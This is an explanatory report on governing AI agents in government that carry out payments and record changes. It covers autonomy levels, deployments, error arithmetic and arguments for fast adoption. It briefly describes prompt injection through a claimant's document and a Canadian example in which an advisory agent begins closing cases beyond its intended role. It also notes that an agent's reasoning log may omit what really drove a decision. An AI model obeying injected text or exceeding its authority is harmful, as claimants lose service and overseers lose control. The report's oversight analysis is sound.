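# Governing government software that acts: payments, commands and operations carried out by AI

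## What separates software that acts from software that advises

Governments use software both to inform decisions and to carry them out. An advisory system produces analysis, forecasts or recommendations, which have no effect until a person acts on them. One example is a program that scores tax returns for fraud risk and leaves it to an inspector to open a case. An acting system changes a record, an account, a machine or some other external system with no further human step. It may follow rules that programmers wrote decades ago or use AI. The newest acting systems are AI agents, in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses the steps and tools for reaching a goal.

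Nearly all governments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, have adopted AI in some form. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift under way from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that pursue goals on a government's behalf. People disagree about how much authority such systems should have. Some want governments to adopt them quickly, others would expand their powers step by step as evidence comes in, and others would limit them to advice.

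### The test and the official definitions

Software acts, rather than advises, when its output changes an external system with no further human step, regardless of how clever the software is or how serious its subject. New York City's MyCity chatbot, discussed in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The advice was harmful, but thechatbot was still an advisory system because any change came from the employers who followed it. A twenty-line script that stopped a pension whenever a death certificate arrived would be an acting system.

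Applying the test means tracing where the output goes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives an illustrative example of an agent meant only to draft replies to the public and route their cases. In the ticketing system, some reply and routing actions automatically mark a case as closed. During a surge in demand, the agent begins closing cases, and some people get incomplete service. Its designers intended it only to advise, but its connection to the ticketing system allowed it to act.

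Official definitions draw the line elsewhere, and they differ from one another. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026, compares existing definitions. According to the OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, adds that the paper separates autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, the capacity to form goals and reason about them. A thermostat, for example, has autonomy but not agency.

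Canada's definition of an AI agent is almost the same as the OECD's, but its "agentic AI" can consist of a single agent. One agent paying benefits would therefore count as agentic AI for Canada but, in the OECD's usual sense of the term, only as an AI agent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no universally agreed definition exists, and it treats agency as a matter of degree. It emphasises an agent's ability to make and adjust plans when the user has not spelled out the actions a goal requires. In its customer service example, a generative AI system can answer a question about an order's status, while an agent could work with other software to process the return.

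The Canadian guide comes closest to the test used here, because it defines agentic AI more by what a system does than by what it produces. But none of the three bodies requires an agent to act without a human step. A system that planned a payment and waited for an official's permission could qualify as an agent under all three definitions, although it changes no account by itself. An old rule-based program that sent thousands of payments overnight would fall outside GAO's definition, because it makes no plans.

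Vendors use the word even more broadly. Microsoft's *What is agentic AI?*, a training page for public employees, counts chatbots that answer questions about permits, and even scheduled reporting tools, as early agents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots while McKinsey appears to include them. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* explains the problem for a government buyer. If a contract asks for "agentic capabilities" without saying what the system must do, one vendor can supply a chatbot and another a system with more autonomy than the buyer realises, and both will have met the terms. Copying an existing definition may not improve the drafting. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) examined eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and identified technical inaccuracies in each definition.

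### Rule-based software that acts

Software acted long before language models existed. Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems into five classes. The oldest class is hand-coded systems, in which programmers write the rules directly. Florida and Texas use such systems to determine eligibility for public benefits.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost control of its order router for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million as a result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The SEC found that the router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function that Knight had stopped using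 in 2003. That function had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest the function.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When the market opened, orders carrying that switch reached the eighth server and started the old function, which now had no working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, close to 1,500 a second.

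Knight had staff monitoring its trading, but they could not keep up. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those servers too.

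The router had standing permission to commit Knight's money, and it kept doing so while people looked for the fault. It did this without any learning or planning. A government payment system with that kind of permission carries the same kind of risk, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

### How an AI agent works

A language model lets software choose its own steps, whereas Knight's programmers had fixed every step in advance, including some they had forgotten. The builders of an AI agent set its goal, tools and limits, and the model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. GAO describes a cycle of sensing, processing and acting, and the Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum background* describes a nearly identical one. An agent that handles correspondence about benefits would work roughly as follows.

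1. A trigger starts the run. This may be an official's instruction, a new form in an inbox, a date, or a change in another database.
2. The program around the model assembles a text containing the goal, the rules, a list of available tools and any relevant material from memory.
3. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to another program to do something: look up this tenant's rent, or pay this sum into this account.
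4. The surrounding program checks whether the agent has permission to make that call. If it has, the program carries out the call using the agent's credentials, meaning the account name and keys that the database or payment system recognises. If the call needs a person's permission, it waits in a queue.
5. The result, perhaps a rent figure or an error message, joins the text in front of the model, and the model chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, the run reaches a limit or someone stops it.

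An agent has a short-term memory, which is the record of its current run, and a long-term memory, such as stored case notes that it searches and adds to the text it reads. Both affect later steps, so a wrong figure in the notes can resurface months later. Outside material enters the same text as the official instructions, so the agent can mistake words hidden in a claimant's document for a command, a problem known as prompt injection.

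The model only produces text. It can move money only through the tools and credentials around it, so the same model can advise in one office and act in the next. If its credential only allows it to read the benefits database, it can at most inform someone, but if the credential allows it to write to the payment system, it can make payments. Security engineers therefore insist on least privilege, which means giving a program only the access that its present task needs. The Canadian guide recommends read-only access by default, with the ability to send or update added for the specific step that requires it. It also recommends a distinct identity for each agent and a log of each tool call with the tool's name, the time and the outcome. The log must be kept in a system that the agent cannot change.

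### Levels of autonomy

The Government of Canada uses the example of scheduling a meeting to illustrate four levels of autonomy. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper also has four levels, which describe how far software can go before a person intervenes. The two scales match at the low end and differ increasingly towards the high end.

| Canada's level | Scheduling a meeting | Nearest OECD level |
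|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Software suggests times; a person picks one and sends the invitations | None: the software recommends, and only a person decides whether to act |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Software proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval | Low: the software proceeds only if a person approves |
| 3. High autonomy | On a general instruction, software schedules the meeting, logs what it did and notifies the user | Medium if the user can stop it in time, otherwise high |
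| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Software watches for changes in availability, proposes or makes new arrangements within set constraints, and passes exceptions to a person | Medium or high, depending on the same thing |

The line between advising and acting falls between levels 2 and 3. The OECD's medium level, at which software acts unless somebody intervenes, has no exact counterpart in Canada's scheme, because Canada's example leaves unclear whether the user learns of the meeting before or after the invitations go out. The order hardly matters for a meeting, but it determines whether anyone can prevent a mistaken payment. Canada's fourth level also considers whether the software starts work without a fresh request, which the OECD's scale does not measure.

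A system's task is a poor guide to its level of autonomy. In slides on an earlier classification scheme, the OECD (2022) listed a credit-scoring system's task as forecasting, which sounds like advice, but still rated its autonomy of action as medium.

### One housing-benefit claim, four designs

In an invented scheme, the monthly benefit equals a tenant's rent minus 30 per cent of her income. One tenant earns £1,000 a month and pays £600, half the rent on a shared flat, so the correct award is £300. The software misreads the tenancy agreement, takes the full £1,200 as her rent and calculates an award of £900.

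In an assistive design, the software recommends £900 to a housing officer, who decides on the award and must enter it in the payment system herself. Until she does, the error is a wrong number on a screen, and she can ignore it. If she accepts the figure, the overpayment is real, but it results from a decision she made and can explain.

A semi-autonomous design fills in the payment order and holds it at an approval step until a named person permits it. The officer still decides, but she now approves a payment instead of making it herself. If she spots an error and rejects the draft, no money has moved, but a single click of approval sends the payment to the tenant's account, and the office must then recover it.

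At the third level, the software pays by itself within limits and reports afterwards. Suppose managers let it settle any complete claim of up to £1,000 a month, so no official decides this tenant's claim. It pays the £900 the same day, and an officer may read about it in a report on Friday. The office can easily reverse the entry in its accounts, but it can't easily recover £600 from someone who earns £1,000 and has already spent the money. The software will also repeat the misreading wherever tenants share a flat. If the office overpaid 2,000 such claims by £600 each, it would overpay £1.2 million in a month without any payment exceeding the limit. A ceiling on total payments could prevent that, but Knight had no such firm-wide ceiling connected to its router.

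Software with the adaptive design keeps acting after it makes the award. Say it got the rent right and has been paying £300. In the fifth month the tenant's employer pays her £1,000 in back pay, so the payroll record shows an income of £2,000. The software calculates £600 minus £600 and cuts the award to nothing. She did not apply for anything that month, and no official looked at her file. Officials had chosen the data feed and the constraints, perhaps a year earlier. The office can pay the missing £300 within days of her complaint, but it cannot make her landlord withdraw a notice for unpaid rent. Other decisions may have relied on the false figure in the meantime, and staff will need the action log to find them.

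Current official advice favours the second design in such cases. The Canadian guide calls for a review step whenever an agent's action alters a system's state, such as by spending or updating records. It exempts actions that have demonstrably low impact and are also trivial to reverse, but that exception would not cover a poor tenant's rent money. Australia's guidance lists payments and entitlements among the sensitive actions for advance approval. Practice appears similar. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with developers, companies and public bodies. PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of it reports that none of the 25 organisations had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy, and that human approval was common for irreversible operations such as payments and deleting data. Only 25 of the 74 organisations approached agreed to be interviewed, so more permissive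 users may be missing.

### Speed, reversal and borrowed authority

An advisory system leaves time between its output and any effect, and that is when people catch most of the errors they find. The third and fourth designs remove this interval, so checking must happen before the software runs, through limits and tests, or while it runs, through monitoring and a means of stopping it. Rystrøm and colleagues describe this as a shift from judging single decisions to overseeing a process. A quarterly review of sample files can improve the next quarter's advice, but if the software issues payments itself, the wrong ones will already have gone out.

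The lost interval matters more when an action is harder to reverse. An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects at acceptable cost within a known time. Those effects can extend beyond the software. Restoring yesterday's database record may take a second, but it doesn't withdraw an eviction notice that has already gone out. The Canadian guide makes recoverability one of its two principles for agents, alongside tight limits on their powers. It also calls for legal reviews to identify uses that would be inappropriate because they can't be fully undone. The same command can have different effects in different cases. A payment that arrives a week late is a nuisance to one claimant but causes another to miss a rent payment, so a rule that sorts actions by type alone will misjudge some of them.

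Authority is the least visible of these changes. Only an official acting under a law may award a tenant £300, though anyone may recommend it. Software that makes the award is therefore using a power that the law gave to someone else. The Canadian guide uses the term delegated authority and holds that accountability always rests with a designated human owner, even when the agent acts alone within its permissions. Departments should pause or reassign an agent when its owner leaves, because otherwise it would keep exercising the powers of a vacant post. CSIS proposes that defence agencies record, for every such system, what it can start by itself, what needs human approval and who is responsible when it acts, none of which an accuracy score measures.

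### Where the line blurs

The test does not measure how carefully a person checks the software's output. A housing officer with 200 recommendations to clear before evening may enter every figure as it appears on her screen. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Canadian guide warns that employees under pressure of work can begin to treat recommendations or rankings as decisions, and that they may lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. The first design then works much like the third, except that there is a short delay and an officer's name is on every award.

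CSIS would object to the test on similar grounds. Its brief argues that the useful question is how a system reshapes an organisation's decisions, and gives the hypothetical example of a planning assistant that cuts short a military staff's debate without ever issuing an order. The objection is a strong one, but the two questions can be answered at different times. An official can establish before launch whether a program is able to write to the payment system, but it takes some time in use to learn whether officers still think about what they approve. If they change almost none of its recommendations, the software may be very accurate or they may have stopped looking, and it is impossible to tell which from the approval figures alone. To find out, the Canadian guide suggests having experts occasionally do the task by hand and comparing the results.

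## Where governments already let software act, and how well it works

Most of the AI that civil servants and the public use today answers questions, drafts text or sorts files. Far fewer systems change anything by themselves, and several of the best-known government programmes for AI agents are still plans or pilots.

In the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, 35 of 36 member countries reported using AI in at least one area of government. Thirty-one used it for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 used it in policymaking and 12 in oversight. These figures do not separate systems that act from systems that advise, so a program that pays benefits is counted the same way as a chatbot. The figures on generative AI suggest that governments used it mostly to advise. Twenty countries used it to help public servants with tasks such as drafting and searching, and 15 used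 it to write reports or summaries for decision-makers. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, before most of the programmes described below began, and neither the United States nor Germany took part.

Few countries could produce a better count, because only 13 keep a central list of their government's AI systems. Of those, only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to contribute to it.

Little had changed by June 2026, when the Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (IDB, 2026) still listed chatbots and drafting tools as the most visible uses. The examples that went furthest beyond these were Estonia's Bürokratt, which links AI assistants across more than 18 public bodies so that a citizen can state a need once, and a server that the US Government Publishing Office opened in January 2026 so that outside agents can read official federal documents directly. Both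 help software find information, but as the bank describes them, neither lets an agent change a record.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has set the most ambitious target. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that agentic AI would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that opened the project's strategic track. The news agency report *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026) presents the workshop as the project's operational start.

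The Cabinet approved a strategy on 25 November 2026. As Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports, it repeats the 50 per cent target and adds several others:

- train 80,000 federal employees;
- cut the time that government operations take by at least half;
- improve the quality and accuracy of the government's outputs by 90 per cent;
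- keep at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems within secure government infrastructure.

The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents, accessed through a single secure gateway. Two days later the government named 17 companies as FedAI's first partners. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that the government also signed up nine companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Accenture, for the training programme.

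It will be hard to tell whether the UAE has met these targets. The strategy refers to "models supported by Agentic AI", so an office could count towards the half whether its agent issues licences itself or only drafts letters for staff to sign. It is also unclear whether the half refers to services, transactions or something else. If it refers to services, a government with 100 services could claim success by converting 50 that are rarely used, while staff still handled nearly all transactions.

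The target of raising accuracy by 90 per cent is stranger, because accuracy cannot rise that much if 95 per cent of decisions are already right. The Cabinet may mean a 90 per cent cut in errors, which would lower the error rate in this example from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Checking that in 2028 would require today's error rate, which the announcement doesn't give. It also doesn't give the number of operations that agents have already taken over.

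The public will use the programme through Mira, a "concierge agent" due to open to all users of federal services in March 2027. The Cabinet has told every federal body to connect its services to Mira, and Sky News Arabia's report of the Cabinet meeting (2026) calls it the single, exclusive platform for government services. If people have no other way to reach these services, a fault in Mira would matter much more than a fault in an optional assistant.

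The UAE's industry ministry has reported linking 19 services to Mira and cutting transaction times from five days to five minutes, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*. If officials no longer handle those transactions, this would be one of the clearest civilian cases of AI that acts. But software that collects the documents and hands a complete file to an official could save a similar amount of time, because much of a five-day wait is often spent in a queue.

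Individual emirates have their own programmes. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reports that the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, began a programme in October 2026 that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 public entities. The programme is still at the stage of choosing what to build.

### The US State Department

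The State Department's plans show how a chatbot can turn into a system that acts. In 2024 the department launched StateChat, which translates, drafts and answers questions for staff. Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025) reports that a year later the department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said she wanted "AI agents that will take actions for humans". In one of her examples, a chatbot can tell an employee how many days of annual leave she has left, and an agent could also file the leave slip.

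To file the slip, the agent would need write access to the personnel system. If it misread "the week after next", the wrong date would go on her record.

The State Department moved slowly towards agentic AI. In early 2026 Fletcher said that it would "roll out agentic AI", but its published list of AI uses for 2025 did not explicitly include any agentic tools, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to 'roll out agentic AI'*. In April Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, said the department was still exploring the technology. Her leading candidate for agent work was relocating diplomats, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'* (2026). Thousands of diplomats move every two or three years, with families, pets and children's school needs, and each move involves dozens of the department's systems. Ritualo ruled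 out letting agents make foreign policy decisions and said that employees would be responsible for any actions an agent took for them. In its data and AI strategy, the department also foresees using agents for crisis response and for overseeing foreign aid, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

In July 2026, the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems, began putting $17.3 million into agents for the department's help desk, agents for research and scenario planning, and agents that employees will build themselves. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports the fund's assurance that a person will review "every automated decision". The fund does not say whether the review comes before or after a decision takes effect, so it is unclear whether these agents will be able to act alone.

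The TMF has published forecasts for the project but no results. It expects the project to save more than 100,000 staff hours a year once fully running, and to produce time savings worth about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. If the hours and dollars describe the same savings, each hour is valued at up to $150 in the first year and $200 in the second. For StateChat, the same fund valued nearly 2 million hours at $94 million, or about $47 an hour. The newer forecast may include other employees' time, but the gap is too wide to treat either dollar figure as a measure of what the government will save.

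### Other US civilian agencies

The TMF announced three other investments at the same time. The Department of Transportation will use AI to sort airline complaints, find duplicates and pull out public records, again with a person reviewing each automated decision. The Department of Agriculture will merge ten environmental review systems and use AI to identify applications that qualify for the fastest route. The fund expects the new platform to process 78 per cent of those fast-track applications in "near real time", which would leave little time for an official to read them first. Will's article mentions no human review for that project.

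The agriculture department may not have the staff to keep a person in the loop. One of its IT officials has called doing so "untenable" because of cuts, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*.

The largest of the investments, $52.3 million, will replace software that already acts, the payroll system run by the Department of Agriculture's National Finance Center. Hundreds of thousands of federal employees depend on the system, and few programmers still understand its code. The new platform will be "built around artificial intelligence and automation", which could mean a chatbot that answers questions about payslips or a model that helps calculate pay. A model that helps calculate pay would need far stricter testing.

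Several other government products with AI in their names only answer questions. In October 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, released a test version of a chatbot that answers questions about public workforce data, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, uses what its supplier Salesforce calls an agent. It handles about 100,000 conversations with travellers a month, according to Robles's *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (2026). When the agent tells a traveller what she can pack, it changes no government record, so for that work it is an advisory system.

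The State Department also plans to let some people apply online for their first passport, and they will be able to reach the application through America.gov, the federal government's chatbot (Dille, 2026, *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*). A chatbot that leads someone to a form is still advising, but it would start to act if it filled in and submitted the form.

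### Britain, Ukraine and Chinese local government

The UK government chose the AI company Anthropic to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, its public services website. *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (Tarre, 2026) dates the announcement to 28 January 2026. The assistant will first serve people looking for work or returning to it, who will be able to ask about jobs, training and government support. Anthropic calls it an agentic system that goes beyond answering questions by "actively guiding people through government processes". If a user submits her own benefit claim, though, the assistant is still only giving advice. The announcement came before the pilot, so it contains no completion rate, error rate or cost.

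In September 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation opened Diia.AI, a public assistant on the state's online services portal. The first service it offered in the chat was an income certificate, which a user requests in ordinary words and receives in her account. The certificate is a sensible first service because it repeats what official records already hold, and a user who receives the wrong one can ask again. An agent that misunderstood a request to register a business or change someone's address could do lasting damage.

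The Futian district of Shenzhen, China, introduced 70 "digital employees" in February 2025, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The district reported that they corrected the format of official documents with more than 95 per cent accuracy and cut review time by 90 per cent. It also made a human "guardian" responsible for each one. A program that corrects a draft for an official to send is advisory, even if it is called an employee. The accuracy figure comes from the district itself and concerns formatting, so it does not show how well the same software would decide a case.

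### What the published results measure

Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey had studied the effects of even one government use of AI, whether before or after launch. But 18 said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings, so at least eight of them must have relied on evidence from elsewhere, such as suppliers or other governments.

Some programmes do publish figures. The table includes the StateChat results from TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*.

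| System | Its work | Published result | Basis of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's e-RFP | Drafts procurement documents | 70% less preparation time; 99.9% compliance with procurement rules | Comparison with traditional methods | OECD |
| Iceland's Askur | Answers the public and helps them use services | Handles 90% of citizens' correspondence | Share of correspondence | OECD |
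| Brazil's Alice | Flags suspect public purchases | Audit processing down from 400 days to 8 | Before and after | OECD |
| StateChat | Answers and drafts | 2 hours saved per user per week | Users' own reports | TMF |
| TSA's agent | Answers travellers | 96% of inquiries resolved without passing to staff | Supplier's figure | Robles |
| UAE industry ministry | 19 services through Mira | Five days down to five minutes | Before and after | Technical Review Middle East |

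Most of these systems only advise. Brazil's Alice, for instance, analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth €4.15 billion, but auditors decided what to do about them. Those figures don't measure how many corrupt purchases Alice missed. Only the Emirati and Icelandic systems may complete transactions themselves, and neither system's figure includes an error rate.

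The StateChat figures are hard to reconcile. If all 62,000 employees the tool has reached saved two hours a week, the department would save 124,000 hours a week, or more than 6 million a year. The TMF counts 20,000 hours a week across the tool's top uses, or about 1 million a year, and projects nearly 2 million for 2026. The reported figures could all be true if most employees rarely open the tool and the survey respondents were regular users. People are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, and the TMF describes no comparison with staff who worked without the tool.

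Another weakness of the TSA figure is that a conversation may count as resolved when a traveller gets a wrong answer and closes the window without asking for a person. At 100,000 conversations a month, about 4,000, or 4 per cent, reach staff. A better test would check whether the answers were right in a random sample of the other 96,000.

Any estimate of the time saved by software that acts should subtract the time spent repairing its mistakes. Suppose an official takes half an hour over a benefit claim and an agent takes almost none. On 1,000 claims, the agent saves 500 hours. If it gets 5 per cent of them wrong and each mistake takes four hours to put right, staff spend 200 hours on repairs and the net saving is 300 hours. At an error rate of 12.5 per cent the saving disappears, and this calculation leaves out the claimants' time and losses. A fair trial would assign similar claims at random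 to the agent or to staff and follow both groups for long enough to find the errors. No programme in the table reports such a trial.

### Why long tasks are harder

Tests of agents on realistic work usually report the share of tasks that an agent finishes. According to FedScoop, GAO cited a study in September 2025 in which the best agent could complete about 30 per cent of software development tasks by itself. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date, but scores were that low for a reason that still applies, which is that an agent can do nearly every step correctly and still fail most of its tasks.

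If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failed step spoils the whole task, an agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. With a 99 per cent chance of success at each step, the agent has about a 61 per cent chance of completing a 50-step task (0.99⁵⁰).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
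| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that got 97.6 per cent of its steps right would finish only about 30 per cent of 50-step tasks. Even an improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step decides whether a long process is usable. Suppose a diplomat's relocation took 50 steps and the State Department handled 5,000 moves a year. Staff would have to intervene in nearly 2,000 moves at 99 per cent per step, but only about 250 at 99.9 per cent.

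Steps in real tasks depend on one another, which can raise or lower the result. An early mistake often causes later ones. If an agent records the wrong number of children for a diplomat's family, it may then book the wrong flights, housing and school places, even though each booking matches its records.

Mistakes also cluster in difficult cases, which raises the overall completion rate. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes for the nine families in ten with simple cases, but fails 10 per cent of the steps for the tenth, which has unusual needs. It still gets 99 per cent of steps right on average, and it completes about 90 per cent of all moves, rather than the 61 per cent it would complete if mistakes were spread evenly. But it fails nearly every family with unusual needs. An average completion rate would not show this, so agencies need to publish results for different kinds of case.

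The calculation also assumes that nobody notices a failed step and fixes it. Agents can often do so, because a database returns an error message or a later check finds that two figures disagree. Suppose a check catches nine in ten failures and the agent then repeats the failed step once, with the same 99 per cent chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.99891

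and 50 steps succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Good recovery thus does almost as much as a tenfold cut in the agent's own error rate. If the check catches only half the failures, the agent completes about 78 per cent of tasks.

Recovery can't fix failures that the check misses. In the first example, more than nine in ten of the remaining failed steps are ones nobody has noticed. The agent reports success, and the mistake surfaces when a payment doesn't arrive or a family finds it has no school place. The check therefore has to catch the agent's particular mistakes. Asking the same model to review its own work may not be enough, since it can misread a tenancy agreement the same way twice. A separate rule that compares the award with the rent on record is more likely to catch the error. The IDB describes a proposed design that runs such checks in a separate layer outside the model, assessing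 each action as it happens. In experiments, this layer blocked high-risk actions while preserving the system's results.

Repeating a step can do harm. If an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the payment may already have gone through, and sending it again could pay the claimant twice. Engineers deal with this by giving each payment order a unique reference, so the payment system can detect a repeated order and ignore it. An agent placed on top of an old system may not have that protection, and Fletcher has said she wants to "slap AI agents on top of older systems" to give the State Department more time.

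## The case for adopting it quickly

Supporters of rapid adoption start with the harm that slow and confusing government already does. In *The Agentic State* (2025), Luukas Ilves, Manuel Kilian and colleagues argue that agents will change government as deeply as the rise of modern bureaucracy did in the 19th century. Ilves, the lead author, is a former chief information officer of Estonia and has advised Ukraine's government. Kilian runs the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, which the World Economic Forum and a German partner launched in 2024.

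The first version came out in May 2025, and an enlarged one followed in October, with more than 20 contributors. The contributors listed in ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* include Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, and Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer. The October version urges governments to start experimenting at once and to adopt agents incrementally. It therefore differs from more cautious writing mainly on how soon to start and how much authority agents should eventually have.

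### A government made of workflows

In GovInsider's *Agentic state vision requires an ecosystem-wide approach to data innovation and stewardship*, Kilian calls government "a bundle of workflows", many of them already written down in laws and rules. In his example, parents of a newborn must register the birth and apply for benefits. In his design, an agent with information about the family's circumstances would start these procedures itself. To check whether the family qualifies for housing support, the only information it would need is whether their income was below a threshold.

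The October version divides government into twelve functions. In six of them, agents would do work whose results the public can see.

| Function | The authors' complaint | What agents would do |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Separate portals and forms | Assemble services around one person's needs |
| Internal workflows | Fixed procedures that stall on unusual cases | Pursue a target and pass the hardest cases to staff |
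| Policy and rule-making | Rules that stay the same for years | Simulate changes and adjust detailed rules |
| Regulatory compliance | Periodic inspections and reports | Check companies' data continuously |
| Crisis response | Slow co-ordination between agencies | Detect threats and start the first response |
| Procurement | Slow and overly formal tenders | Find suppliers and negotiate within set limits |

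The other six functions support this work: agent governance, data and privacy, technical infrastructure, cybersecurity, public finance, and people and leadership.

The authors complain that agencies have often copied paper procedures onto screens without making them any faster. Conventional automation struggles when a decision needs judgement, or when the facts are in scanned letters, handwritten notes and databases with inconsistent formats. An agent could read this material as it stands. Under the authors' plan for internal workflows, civil servants would give the agent a target, such as approving 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. The agent would check each application against the rules and issue a draft permit, changing its approach as needed to meet the target. Civil servants would supervise it and deal with exceptions.

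An agent that drafts a permit and stops there only advises. The agent in another of the paper's examples clearly acts, because it would decide routine benefit claims from start to finish. It would do so with over 97 per cent accuracy and explain each decision in plain language.

### How the authors would oversee agents

Ilves and colleagues set out their main safeguards in the May version's chapter on rule-making, where agents would have some of their greatest powers. Legislators would choose broad goals, and agents would adjust specific rules and thresholds "with limited or no human intervention". The authors suggest four protections:

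- a log that traces every decision back to the agent's reasoning steps;
- a way for people to contest or override high-risk decisions while the system is running;
- a legal link between each agent and a responsible person or institution;
- public figures on fairness, errors and service quality, updated throughout the system's life.

Governments would also keep a central register of authorised agents, with each agent's scope, its history of rollbacks and a switch to stop it. They could rent computing power from companies, but they should own the register, the coded rules and the means of redress. The October version makes agent governance a separate function. According to yamenajjour's *Vision Paper*, a short summary, it links agents' actions to authorised human officials and gives citizens a framework for appeals.

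That link to officials fixes a weakness in the May version, which let an agency name itself as the responsible institution without making any particular person answerable for a wrong permit. The reasoning log is less dependable than it sounds, because the model generates that text too and may leave out what actually led to the decision. A record of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent did, although it doesn't explain why.

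The authors also ask whether human review can become a costly habit that officials should have to justify, and whether people who insist on dealing with a human should accept a longer wait or "a threshold cost". If that cost were a fee, it would be hardest on the poorest claimants.

### The Emirati government's reasons

In April 2026, the UAE government gave mostly practical reasons for its programme. It expected the programme to cut operating costs, raise productivity and speed up services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. It also wanted to be the first government to use agentic AI on this scale. Sheikh Mohammed described AI as an "executive partner" that would support decisions, evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time.

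The National (2026) reported that he said the government would measure performance by "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". Ministers and directors general will face this assessment during the two-year programme. Speed is the easiest of the three to measure, so ministers have a personal reason to exploit the loose wording of the 50 per cent target. The government also promises a phased rollout based on continuous assessment, but it did not specify in its announcement what results would slow the programme.

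### Supporters who sell the technology

Several of the companies promoting agents to governments also sell them. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among FedAI's partners. An executive of the consultancy Capgemini co-signed a foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026). Deloitte's *Public services, accelerated by agentic AI* (2026) markets agents as an answer to slow manual reviews and tight staffing. Salesforce's *The Rise of the Agentic Government* promotes a survey in which 82 per cent of US government organisations had already adopted AI agents. Salesforce calls the TSA's advisory system an agent, so the 82 per cent may include many chatbots.

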